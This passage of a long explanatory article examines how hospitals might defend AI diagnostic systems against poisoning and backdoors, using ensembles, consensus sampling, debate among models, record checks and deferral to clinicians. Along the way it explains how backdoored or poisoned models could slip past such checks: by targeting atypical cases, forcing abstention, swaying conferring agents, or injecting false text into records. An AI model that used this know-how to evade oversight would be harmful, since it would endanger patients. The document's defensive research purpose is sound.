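| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation under both probes, but it hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. Under the logistic probe, this happened slightly more often.

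This can happen because, in the formula, correlation contributes only about half of the false agreement, and the rest depends on how often each model errs. Two of the five families contained only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs, so they raised the error rates there. When the researchers left them out, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With the mass-mean probe, it was still lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. At best, choosing a second model from another family removed about a tenth of the shared errors.

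False agreement varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A hospital would therefore learn more by testing its own models together on cases with known answers than by counting the companies they came from. On average, disagreement exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate model's errors.

Some shared errors can be found without knowing the correct answers. The researchers gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and two models that accept both must share an error. A hospital could ask its models whether a scan shows a tumour and, separately, whether it shows no tumour. However, this would miss models that are consistently wrong, and a well-made backdoor would presumably produce "no tumour" however the question was worded.

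### Nine judges worth two votes

Correlation also limits how much an ensemble gains from additional members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent voters would carry as much information as the nine models:

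n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average error correlation between pairs. With φ = 0.391, nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models raises this total towards a limit of 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. The 31 models in the MEDLEY demonstrator would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent votes if they had the same average correlation, but nobody has measured their correlation.

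All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, and on the other 22 they were split between two wrong answers. Human review of disagreements would have caught only the 22. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, or about one in 11, so unanimity is a poor reason to skip human review.

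Kohli also tried statistical methods that give more weight to the more accurate models. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, even when they had access to the correct answers.

Many of these items were deliberately ambiguous, and an answer that 40 of the 100 annotators chose still counted as an error. That may have inflated the correlation, since models can share a reasonable interpretation that narrowly lost the human vote. But the result was similar on two related datasets (2.4 and 2.5 votes) and on a task of choosing the better of two responses (2.0 votes).

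Kohli calculated the same figure for human annotators and got 4.0 to 5.8 votes. People's errors evidently overlapped less than the models' did, although the comparison somewhat favours people because a human majority set the correct answers. If the same is true in medicine, a clinician who reads a case before seeing the models' answers would add more independent information than another model would.

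### When a vote improves accuracy

Several recent tests compare a vote among models with the best single model. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers on 3,076 medical exam and research questions from four sets. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 359 bioengineering questions and formed ensembles of the three, five and seven most accurate models. The last column gives the accuracy of the best ensemble the researchers found by trying every combination on the same questions.

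| Test | Best single model | Majority vote | Best ensemble found with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 12 models | 88.3% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| BioEVAL, top 3, 5 or 7 models | 90.0% | 90.0% to 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Kohli, first dataset | 71.8% | 72.0% | not tested |
| Kohli, second dataset | 84.2% | 77.7% | not tested |
| Kohli, third dataset | 91.2% | 88.7% | not tested |

The last column shows an upper limit, because a hospital couldn't know in advance which combination would do best. Even so, the gain over the best single model was only 1.1 percentage points on the medical questions and 2.5 points (nine more correct answers) on BioEVAL. The best BioEVAL ensemble included a very small Qwen model with poor accuracy, whose vote was useful because its errors differed enough from those of the stronger models.

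Whether a vote helps depends on how evenly matched the models are as well as on how their errors overlap. Suppose three models err independently. If one is right on 90% of cases and the others on 80%, the majority is right on 92.8%, which is better than the best model alone. If the weaker two are right on only 70%, the majority is right on 86.8%, and the hospital would do better to follow the best model alone. Correlated errors reduce the gain in the first case. In the medical test, the six smaller models together scored 85.1%, while the best of them scored 86.8% alone.

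Kohli notes that earlier work in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, which is much easier to beat than the best one. The average is a fair comparison for a hospital that doesn't know which model works best on its own patients, but a hospital that has tested its models properly should compare the vote with the best of them.

Some of the apparent shared errors were probably mistakes in the answer keys. In the medical test, all 12 models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. That leaves 42 questions, or 1.4% of the total, that all 12 models seem to have got wrong. The checker might share some of the other models' misconceptions, so the true number could be higher. Human experts also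 wanted to change or remove 16 of the 20 BioEVAL questions that models found hardest, compared with five of the 20 easiest. Some of Wind and colleagues' labels may be wrong too, especially the one for the question that all 34 models missed.

Cost is another argument against voting. Running all 12 models cost 10.2 times as much as running the best one. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest consulting a second model only when the first model's answer is uncertain. This would save money but weaken a defence against poisoning, because a backdoored model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

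An ensemble doesn't need to beat the best model to be useful as a defence. One that is 0.3 percentage points less accurate could well be worth using if it keeps working when an attacker corrupts one of its models. The medical test can't show whether it would, because the researchers didn't corrupt any of the models.

### Honest mistakes and planted ones

Error correlation measured on clean models shows how often the models err on the same cases. A hospital cannot use any of these experiments to predict how many models one poisoning attack would reach, because that depends on the sources the models share.

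Whether models make the same ordinary mistakes doesn't determine whether one attack can compromise them all. Knight and Leveson's programs were written separately and still failed on the same inputs, but an intruder who altered one of them would have left the other 26 untouched. Three diagnostic models might make different mistakes on ordinary scans and yet all have learned the same backdoor from one public dataset. The measured correlation between their errors would be zero until a scan with the trigger arrived, and then all three would be wrong.

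The correlation between clean models' errors does matter when only one model in the ensemble is poisoned. Suppose one of three models has a backdoor that makes it miss a tumour, and the two clean models each miss 5% of tumours, with an error correlation of 0.3. By the formula, both clean models also miss the tumour in 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7%, of these cases. In the other 98.3%, at least one clean model disagrees with the poisoned one, and a clinician reviews the case. So the clean models' shared errors would rarely hide a single poisoned model if the affected patients were typical.

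An attacker could target atypical patients. In the earlier example with easy and hard scans, each clean model errs on half of the hard ones. If the backdoor affects only hard scans, both clean models are wrong on a quarter of them, and the attack stays hidden in those cases. The SafeNet experiments with pictures of clothing showed the same weakness.

When models tend to err on the same cases, they disagree less often, so an attack stands out more from the normal rate of disagreement. In the radiology department example, where the normal disagreement rate was 14%, the attack shifted the subgroup's count by only about 2.5 standard deviations. At 7.5%, the rate in the example with easy and hard scans, the shift would be about 3.5 standard deviations. However, less disagreement also means that more errors not caused by an attack go unreviewed.

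A hospital can use old cases with known outcomes to estimate how strongly its models' errors correlate when none is poisoned, but not how far a poison would spread. Researchers could test the spread directly by planting a harmless falsehood in one source and counting how many models repeat it, much as Osmanovic Thunström did with bixonimania.

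## Consensus sampling: declining to answer when models disagree

A hospital that knows how often its models err and how strongly their errors correlate can work out how well each rule for combining their answers would work if one model were poisoned. The main choice is between following the majority and declining to answer unless the models agree. Consensus sampling, an algorithm from November 2025, gives the second option a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee is much more useful against some kinds of medical error than others.

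### Two clean models and one poisoned one

Suppose three models report whether a scan shows a tumour. Two are clean, and each errs on 10% of cases. The third has a backdoor and is always wrong when the trigger is present.

On a triggered case, the majority is right only if both clean models are right. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of triggered cases, so the majority vote is wrong on 19%, compared with 10% for either clean model alone.

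If the hospital accepts an answer only when all three models agree, a wrong diagnosis is accepted only when both clean models are wrong too. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of triggered cases, and the other 99% go to a clinician. If their errors correlate at 0.3, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of language models, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of triggered cases.

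This rule creates extra work for clinicians on ordinary cases, where the poisoned model behaves like the other two. If the models' errors are independent, all three agree on 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% of these cases, and the other 27% go to a clinician. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 19% go to a clinician.

| Rule | Triggered cases wrong, independent errors | Triggered cases wrong, correlation 0.3 | Ordinary cases sent to a clinician |
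|---|---|---|---|
| Use the poisoned model alone | 100% | 100% | none |
| Follow the majority | 19% | 16.3% | none |
| Answer only if all agree | 1% | 3.7% | 27% (independent) or 19% (correlation 0.3) |

Correlation slightly helps the majority vote, because the clean models' errors then fall on fewer cases.

A department that reads 1,000 scans a day would send up to 270 of them to a clinician, which is a lot of work to guard against an attack that may never happen. However, the reviews would also catch ordinary mistakes. If the models' errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 27 of those 270 cases, so about one review in 10 could correct a diagnosis even without an attack.

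### How consensus sampling works

A vote counts one answer per model, but a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use these probabilities to combine k models, of which at least s are safe. Nobody needs to know which ones are safe, or even to define what an unsafe answer is. The program only has to be able to draw answers from each model and calculate how likely each model was to give any particular answer. It works as follows:

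1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an answer y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

If only a poisoned model would give a particular answer, the other models' probabilities for it are close to zero. The average of the s smallest probabilities is then also close to zero, so the program almost always rejects the answer.

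Kalai and colleagues define a model's risk as the probability that it gives an unsafe answer to a particular prompt. They prove that

risk of the combined system ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

This guarantee holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", whatever the other k − s models do. A larger R makes the system answer more often but weakens the guarantee. To get a backdoor past the algorithm, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. The method is less promising against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because one jailbreak often works on many models.

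Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a picture generator. Two sources produced ordinary pictures, and a third hid a credit card number in each picture without visibly changing the image. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one over 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four rounds. However, the two safe sources were the same model, which made it as easy as possible for them to agree.

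### Why the guarantee is weaker for ordinary misdiagnosis

Multiplying the safe models' risk by R does little harm if that risk is tiny. A clean model would hardly ever hide a particular credit card number in a picture by chance, so even 10 times that risk is negligible. But clean diagnostic models often make ordinary mistakes, so multiplying their risk could do much more harm.

Take a scan that shows a tumour. Two clean models each give a probability of 90% to "tumour" and 10% to "clear", and the poisoned model gives 100% to "clear". With s = 2, the algorithm produces these results:

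| Rounds allowed | "Tumour" (right) | "Clear" (wrong) | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 74% | 16.5% | 9% |
| No limit | 82% | 18% | 0% |

Consensus sampling removes much of the effect of the poison, compared with picking one of the three models at random, which would give the wrong answer 40% of the time. But even with a single round, consensus sampling is wrong as often as a clean model would be. Drawing one answer from each model and requiring all three to match would be wrong only 1% of the time, but would abstain the other 99%.

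Many diagnostic models are deterministic, meaning that each one always gives the same answer to the same scan. With such models, consensus sampling amounts to a voting rule, because it can accept an answer only if more than k − s of the k models give it. With three models, s = 2 requires a majority and s = 1 requires unanimity. A hospital using deterministic models would therefore still face the choice in the worked example.

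### The need for overlap

The safety guarantee would also hold for a system that always abstains, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate limit on abstention. It requires a majority of the models to be safe, and it depends on the overlap between the safe models. For two models, the overlap is

Δ = Σ min(p₁(y), p₂(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is 1 if the models give every answer the same probability and 0 if they have no answer in common. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the system abstains with a probability of at most 0.9ᴿ. Getting this below 10% takes 22 rounds, and the safety guarantee then allows 22 times the safe models' average risk.

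For long texts, overlap can be tiny even if the models agree about the patient. Suppose two clean models each write a 100-word report, and at each word there is a 5% chance that a model picks a wording the other would never use. Their overlap is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a poisoned third model assigned zero probability to all of their reports, the system would need about 230 rounds to have a 50% chance of answering.

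Narang and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared consensus sampling with their own method, which combines models one token at a time. In one test, each model began its answers with a different word, so no two models ever gave the same complete answer, and consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests. In another test, where some models were trained on bad medical advice, consensus sampling gave almost no medical answers. Both results are partly due to the cautious assumption that only one model was safe.

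Overlap is much less of a problem for short answers. For a yes-or-no finding, overlap means that the models give the same answer, so a hospital could apply the method to the question "is there a tumour?" and let a single model write the report. But a backdoor in that model could still change the report's wording.

### A version that always answers

In December 2025, another team modified the algorithm because it abstained frequently. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. If it has rejected every candidate after R rounds, it takes the rejected answers that came closest to being accepted and returns the one with the most support from the models that rated it highest.

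The paper assumes that fewer than half of the models are unsafe. Its risk limit includes an extra term, the probability that the original algorithm would have abstained multiplied by the probability that the fallback answer is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible because the probability of abstaining shrinks as R grows. But in its experiments, the original algorithm abstained about 72% of the time, so the term was far from negligible.

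In the main result, the share of cases ending in an answer from a safe model rose from 20% to 83%, with every abstention counted as a failure. For a hospital that passes abstentions to a clinician, the more important figure is how often the system returns an unsafe model's answer, which can be calculated from the same results.

| Unsafe models | Original: abstains | Original: unsafe model's answer | New version: unsafe model's answer |
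|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 71.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Half | 72.5% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 83.0% | 15.6% | 32.1% |

The new version let through about twice as many answers from unsafe models as the original, both when fewer than half of the models were unsafe and when the unsafe models colluded. It probably suits a chatbot with no human backup, but not a hospital that has clinicians available. The original doesn't look reliable in these conditions either: when it did answer, 28% of its answers came from unsafe models in the first condition and over 90% under collusion. The unsafe models were simulated, and the experiment recorded which model an answer came from rather than whether the answer was harmful.

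The team also added a feedback step. If someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the program stops using the model that gave it the highest probability, at least for similar questions. The step identified an unsafe model about 90% of the time. In a hospital, the feedback might be a biopsy result or a cancer that shows up months later, so it would work slowly.

### Forcing the system to abstain

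An attacker may want only to overload the clinicians, as in the 20-hospital example. Kalai and colleagues note that with s = 1, an adversary can force the system to abstain. The same is true of any rule that requires unanimity, because one dissenting model can block an answer. In the three-model example, a poisoned model that was always wrong would raise reviews from 270 to 990 a day.

However, such an attack would be easy to notice. With independent errors, each model normally disagrees with the other two on about 9% of cases. A model that was always wrong would disagree with them on 81%. Even a model that only doubled its normal rate of disagreement would add 90 reviews a day, about 10 standard deviations above normal. The hospital could switch it off the next morning. If two of the three models were poisoned, though, the clean model would be the one disagreeing with the other two, and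 the hospital might switch it off by mistake.

Attackers can also target the step that assigns cases to experts. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks on systems that learn which expert should get each case. Some attacks alter the input so that a case goes to a less accurate expert, and others send extra cases to one chosen expert.

A rule between majority and unanimity would make blocking harder. Suppose five models each err on 10% of ordinary cases, and the hospital accepts any answer that at least four of them give. The table compares this rule with unanimity among three models. The figures for correlated errors use the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for such errors.

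| | All of three | Four of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases reviewed, independent errors | 27% | 8% |
| Ordinary cases reviewed, correlation 0.3 | 19% | 10% |
| Triggered cases wrong, independent errors | 1% | 0.4% |
| Triggered cases wrong, correlation 0.3 | 3.7% | 4.2% |

In both columns, one model is poisoned. The four-of-five rule cuts the number of reviews by roughly half or more, with similar protection. A single poisoned model also can't block an answer when the other four agree, which happens in about 66% of cases if errors are independent. But the hospital would need five models with separate sources, and finding them may be harder than paying for them.

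### Equally good models that disagree

Clean models can disagree about a patient even when they have the same design and training data. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and blood cells, for *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). For each combination of image type and design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer.

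In the main set of 1,000 models, the researchers found only two whose overall accuracy differed by a statistically significant amount from that of the best model in their group. Yet the models often disagreed about individual patients, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The share of images whose diagnosis depended on the choice of model ranged from 1.2%, for one model design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound models were trained on only 546 images, which probably explains much of the difference.

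A patient might therefore get one diagnosis rather than another only because of a random number, and the hospital's validation figures would look the same either way.

Lockfisch and colleagues also tested ensembles of two, five and ten models that answered only when all members agreed. These ensembles answered fewer cases but were right more often when they answered. Two ensembles also usually agreed with each other more than two single models did. On chest X-rays, however, some wrong diagnoses remained because all the models made the same mistake.

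Larger models disagreed less when they were also more accurate. On eye scans, a larger version of one design raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger version was no more accurate, and agreement hardly changed.

The study cites a rule of thumb that two such models disagree on about as many cases as each one gets wrong. Two models that each err on 10% of yes-or-no cases would then disagree on 10% and both be wrong on 5%. If a poisoned third model were added, the unanimity rule would let through wrong answers on 5% of triggered cases, rather than the 1% expected if the two models' errors were independent. Retraining one design with different random numbers is therefore an easy way to get an ensemble but a poor defence, even leaving aside the models' shared training data.

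An ensemble can also answer without unanimity. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a statistical test that lets an ensemble answer when the majority is large enough that a similar ensemble would very probably agree. On several standard datasets, this removed all the inconsistent predictions measured, with abstention rates as low as 1.5%. An answer that passes the test can still be wrong, because the test only checks that the answer doesn't depend on random numbers.

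### How often unanimous answers are wrong

The value of unanimity depends heavily on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four language models from different families. On competition mathematics problems, the panel was unanimous on 85% of questions and right on 99.5% of those. Its unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that includes medicine. These figures were lower because all four models more often gave the same wrong answer.

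In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) compared eight answers to each medical question from one model, rather than answers from different models. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, all eight first answers agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

They then tried to find the wrong unanimous answers by looking for evidence against each one and asking the model again. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed on 14% to 26.5% of the questions where it had been wrong, but on only 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it had been right. The difference is useful, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

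Wang and colleagues combined this check with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported each other, and used the result to choose a cut-off designed to keep the error rate below 15%. On MedQA, the system then answered about 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9% of those answers wrong. The rest would go to a clinician. The 15% limit is guaranteed only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, and questions with a rare trigger probably wouldn't.

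### Models that confer before answering

These rules work only if each model answers without seeing the others' answers. Some medical systems instead have several models discuss a case, as doctors do, and report a joint decision. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it also removes the disagreement that would send a case to a clinician.

In the experiments in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A verifier's vote could correct errors before the debate but had no effect afterwards. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports a similar problem in medical question answering.

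Wang and colleagues found that agreement reached late was less reliable. When the eight answers agreed at once, 13.4% of the results were wrong, compared with 58.2% when agreement took until the fourth round. Part of the difference arises because harder questions take longer. The system also told the model to move towards more certain answers after the first round, so some of the agreement came from the instructions. A hospital that wants its models to confer should therefore keep their first answers and use those to decide which cases need review.

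Conferring also lets poisoned models influence clean ones. Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, had one language model play a doctor and others play assistants who all recommended the same wrong drug. With four such assistants, the AI doctor gave a wrong prescription on 98% to 100% of 50 questions, depending on its instructions. When the researchers added a verifier that compared each prescription with the guidelines, every final answer was correct.

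Both results look stronger than they are. The doctor with the 100% failure rate had a fixed rule to follow the assistants once enough of them agreed, so its failure was almost inevitable. The researchers also counted any difference from the reference answer as harmful, including a different dose. A doctor told to reason independently failed on 98% of questions, often with the right drug at the wrong dose. The results table doesn't include a doctor with honest assistants, so it's hard to know how many of these errors the attack caused. The verifier had access to the reference answers, which a real hospital wouldn't have.

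The experiment also included no honest assistants to dispute the falsehood. It shows that a model can accept a falsehood when a group agrees on it, but it doesn't show what happens when one poisoned model joins several clean ones.

### Checking the decision against the patient's findings

An attacker can also mislead a group of models without poisoning any of them, by adding false text to the patient's record. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one false passage to each case and measured how often a correct answer changed to the one the attacker wanted. They compared single models with MDAgents and MedAgents, two systems in which several copies of a language model discuss a case.

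| System | Base model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Qwen | 28.7% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents | Qwen | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents | Qwen | 21.7% | 4.2% |
| Single model | Llama | 52.2% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents | Llama | 60.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion improved results slightly with Qwen and worsened them with Llama, because every participant read the same false passage. In the Llama version of MDAgents, most members of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and almost two thirds under attack.

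Sakib and colleagues noticed that when a model had followed a false passage, it usually rejected the same passage if they asked it to check that text separately. Their defence, published in October 2026, uses this in four steps:

1. A small model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A second model checks whether any judgement in the record supports the system's decision. If none does, the decision stands.
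3. Otherwise, a model checks every judgement against the findings.
4. The program deletes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

Accuracy on cases without an attack changed by less than half a percentage point, and the extra computing cost about $2 per 1,000 records. The defence was weaker against an attacker who could see the system's answer and rewrite the passage up to five times. These attacks succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

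The defence also deletes some correct judgements, especially on hard questions. On the hardest set, MDAgents was right 37% of the time with the plain record and 83% when the researchers added a true note pointing to the correct answer, as a specialist's opinion might in a hospital. With the defence, accuracy with the note fell to 52%, because the checking model often lacked the knowledge to confirm it.

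It can't detect a false finding, such as an altered laboratory value, because it takes the findings as given. It would probably also miss a backdoor in the models themselves. If a poisoned model calls a malignant tumour benign and nothing in the record supports that diagnosis, the second step finds no suspicious judgement and the wrong decision stands.

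## CoDoC: learning when to hand a case to a clinician

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from Google researchers, decides whether to hand a case to a clinician by estimating, from past cases, whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right. A unanimity rule, by contrast, hands over every case on which the models disagree, even if the clinician is more likely than the models to get it wrong. In a simulation on old British mammograms, CoDoC cut clinicians' reading by two thirds and was slightly more accurate than the clinicians. However, its estimate depends on the model's confidence score, which a backdoor can distort.

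### The rule for a single case

Deferral makes sense when

model's expected error > clinician's expected error + cost of review

Suppose a model gives a diagnosis with 93% confidence, and its answers at that level are right 93% of the time, so its expected error is 7%. The clinician errs on 8% of such cases. The hospital would accept up to two extra errors per 100 cases to spare the clinician 100 reviews, so it adds 2 percentage points to the clinician's error rate when comparing the two. The total of 10% is higher than the model's 7%, so the hospital should keep the model's answer. It should hand over only cases in which the model's confidence is below 90%.

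Whether to hand over a case depends on the clinician's skill. If the clinician errs on only 3% of a certain kind of case, handing one over carries a penalty of 5 points, and a case of that kind that the model diagnoses with 93% confidence should go to the clinician.

### Learning to defer

Older methods, known as rejection learning, charge the same fixed price for every case that a model declines to answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced this price with the error that the human actually makes, and called the result learning to defer. Training minimises

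Σ [(1 − sᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, dᵢ) + sᵢ γ]

Here yᵢ is the true diagnosis of case i, mᵢ is the model's answer and dᵢ is the doctor's. The loss ℓ measures how wrong an answer is, sᵢ is 1 if the system hands the case to the doctor and 0 otherwise, and γ is the penalty for a review. If the doctor is equally reliable on every case, the formula reduces to rejection learning.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

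A count of errors is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, so the training program has no slope to follow. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) replaced the count with a smoother measure that treats "hand over" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses. Training raises the score of the correct diagnosis in every case, and also raises the score of "hand over" in cases that the expert got right. They proved that the best solution under this measure defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

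Training the model and the deferral rule together lets the model concentrate on cases that the expert finds hard. In a test with 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training.

Most hospitals couldn't do this, because they buy diagnostic models in a fixed form that they aren't allowed to retrain.

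### How CoDoC finds the cases to hand over

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023, left the diagnostic model unchanged and trained only the deferral rule. CoDoC needs three numbers for each past case: the model's score from 0 (no disease) to 1 (disease), the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It never processes the image. Training has three steps:

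1. Divide the past cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician reported it, and work out how the model's scores are distributed in each group.
2. At each score, estimate how much more often the clinician is right than the model. The hospital chooses how heavily missed disease counts compared with false alarms.
3. Hand over new cases whose scores fall where the clinician has the advantage.

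In the first step, the program smooths the distributions so that each case also counts towards nearby scores. Without smoothing, many cut-offs may fit a small set of cases equally well, and it is impossible to tell from the data which would work best on new patients.

CoDoC usually accepts very low scores as "no disease" and very high scores as "disease", and leaves the cases in between for a clinician to read.

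### What the simulations found

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. The tuberculosis test used five commercial AI products and chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, which is the share of healthy people the system correctly clears.

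| Test | AI alone | Clinicians alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, handing over to two readers | 64.9% / 93.9% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| UK mammograms, handing over to one reader | 64.9% / 93.9% | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.4% / 96.5% |
| US mammograms, a second AI model | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 84.5% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| US mammograms, a population new to the AI | 48.3% / 86.3% | 50.0% / 88.0% | 50.0% / 91.2% |
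| Tuberculosis, product 3 | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, product 5 | 92.8% / 69.1% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

In the first row, CoDoC reduced the average number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than the two readers, although the rounded specificities in the table imply about 20%. The number of women called back for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000.

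The version with one reader needed a human for only 15% of the women. The paper describes this version as more accurate than double reading, although it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. That description probably relies on the study's statistical margin, under which differences of up to five percentage points counted as equivalent. The results for the second AI model are also less certain than they look, because a sensitivity of 96.7% appears to mean that 29 of 30 cancers were found.

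For two of the five tuberculosis products, CoDoC did not significantly improve on the AI alone. To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten separate handover regions. Even with this unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing. These two products were much better than the radiologists, and their scores gave little indication of when a radiologist would have done better.

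All of these results come from old records. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) calls the research "purely theoretical". No hospital appears to have published a prospective trial of CoDoC since.

The closest practical parallel is software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Its appeal, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, is that radiologists are scarce and only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss whether the UK could remove the human reader from these cases. A backdoor could exploit the lack of a human reader by making the software classify diseased lungs as normal, as it could with MEDLEY's single model for routine cases.

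### How clinicians react to a handover

CoDoC's simulations assume that clinicians would read a deferred case the same way they read it originally. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute breathing problems, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. In one group, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

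On the conditions where this happened, clinicians missed a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. The rate was 41% in a separate group that was shown the AI's wrong predictions. Withholding wrong predictions therefore prevented unnecessary treatments but didn't stop clinicians from missing needed ones. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition.

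If the error rate of the clinician in the worked example rose by the same proportion, the expected error would go from 8% to about 10.8%. The hospital should then keep the model's answer whenever its confidence is above about 87%, rather than 90%. For a defence against poisoning, the type of error matters more. A backdoor that hides tumours harms patients through missed diagnoses, and even when the case is successfully handed to a clinician, the clinician could be more likely than usual to miss the tumour.

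The effect may be smaller in practice. It appeared mainly among clinicians who had never used such software, and the AI still displayed its predictions for the patient's other conditions. A hospital could also mix deferred cases with ordinary ones so that the reader doesn't know which ones the AI deferred.

### Later systems

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The standard method reached 92.0% accuracy, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, in which the radiologist sees the AI's suggestion, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a human.

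A version that was given only the name of the disease, without the image or the AI's answer, did equally well. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing the best reader for each disease, which a hospital could do with a simple list. The list would be harder for a backdoor to manipulate because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But if it assigns a disease to the AI, no human would read those cases.

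*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Combining them cut the need for a radiologist by 73.7–92.0%.

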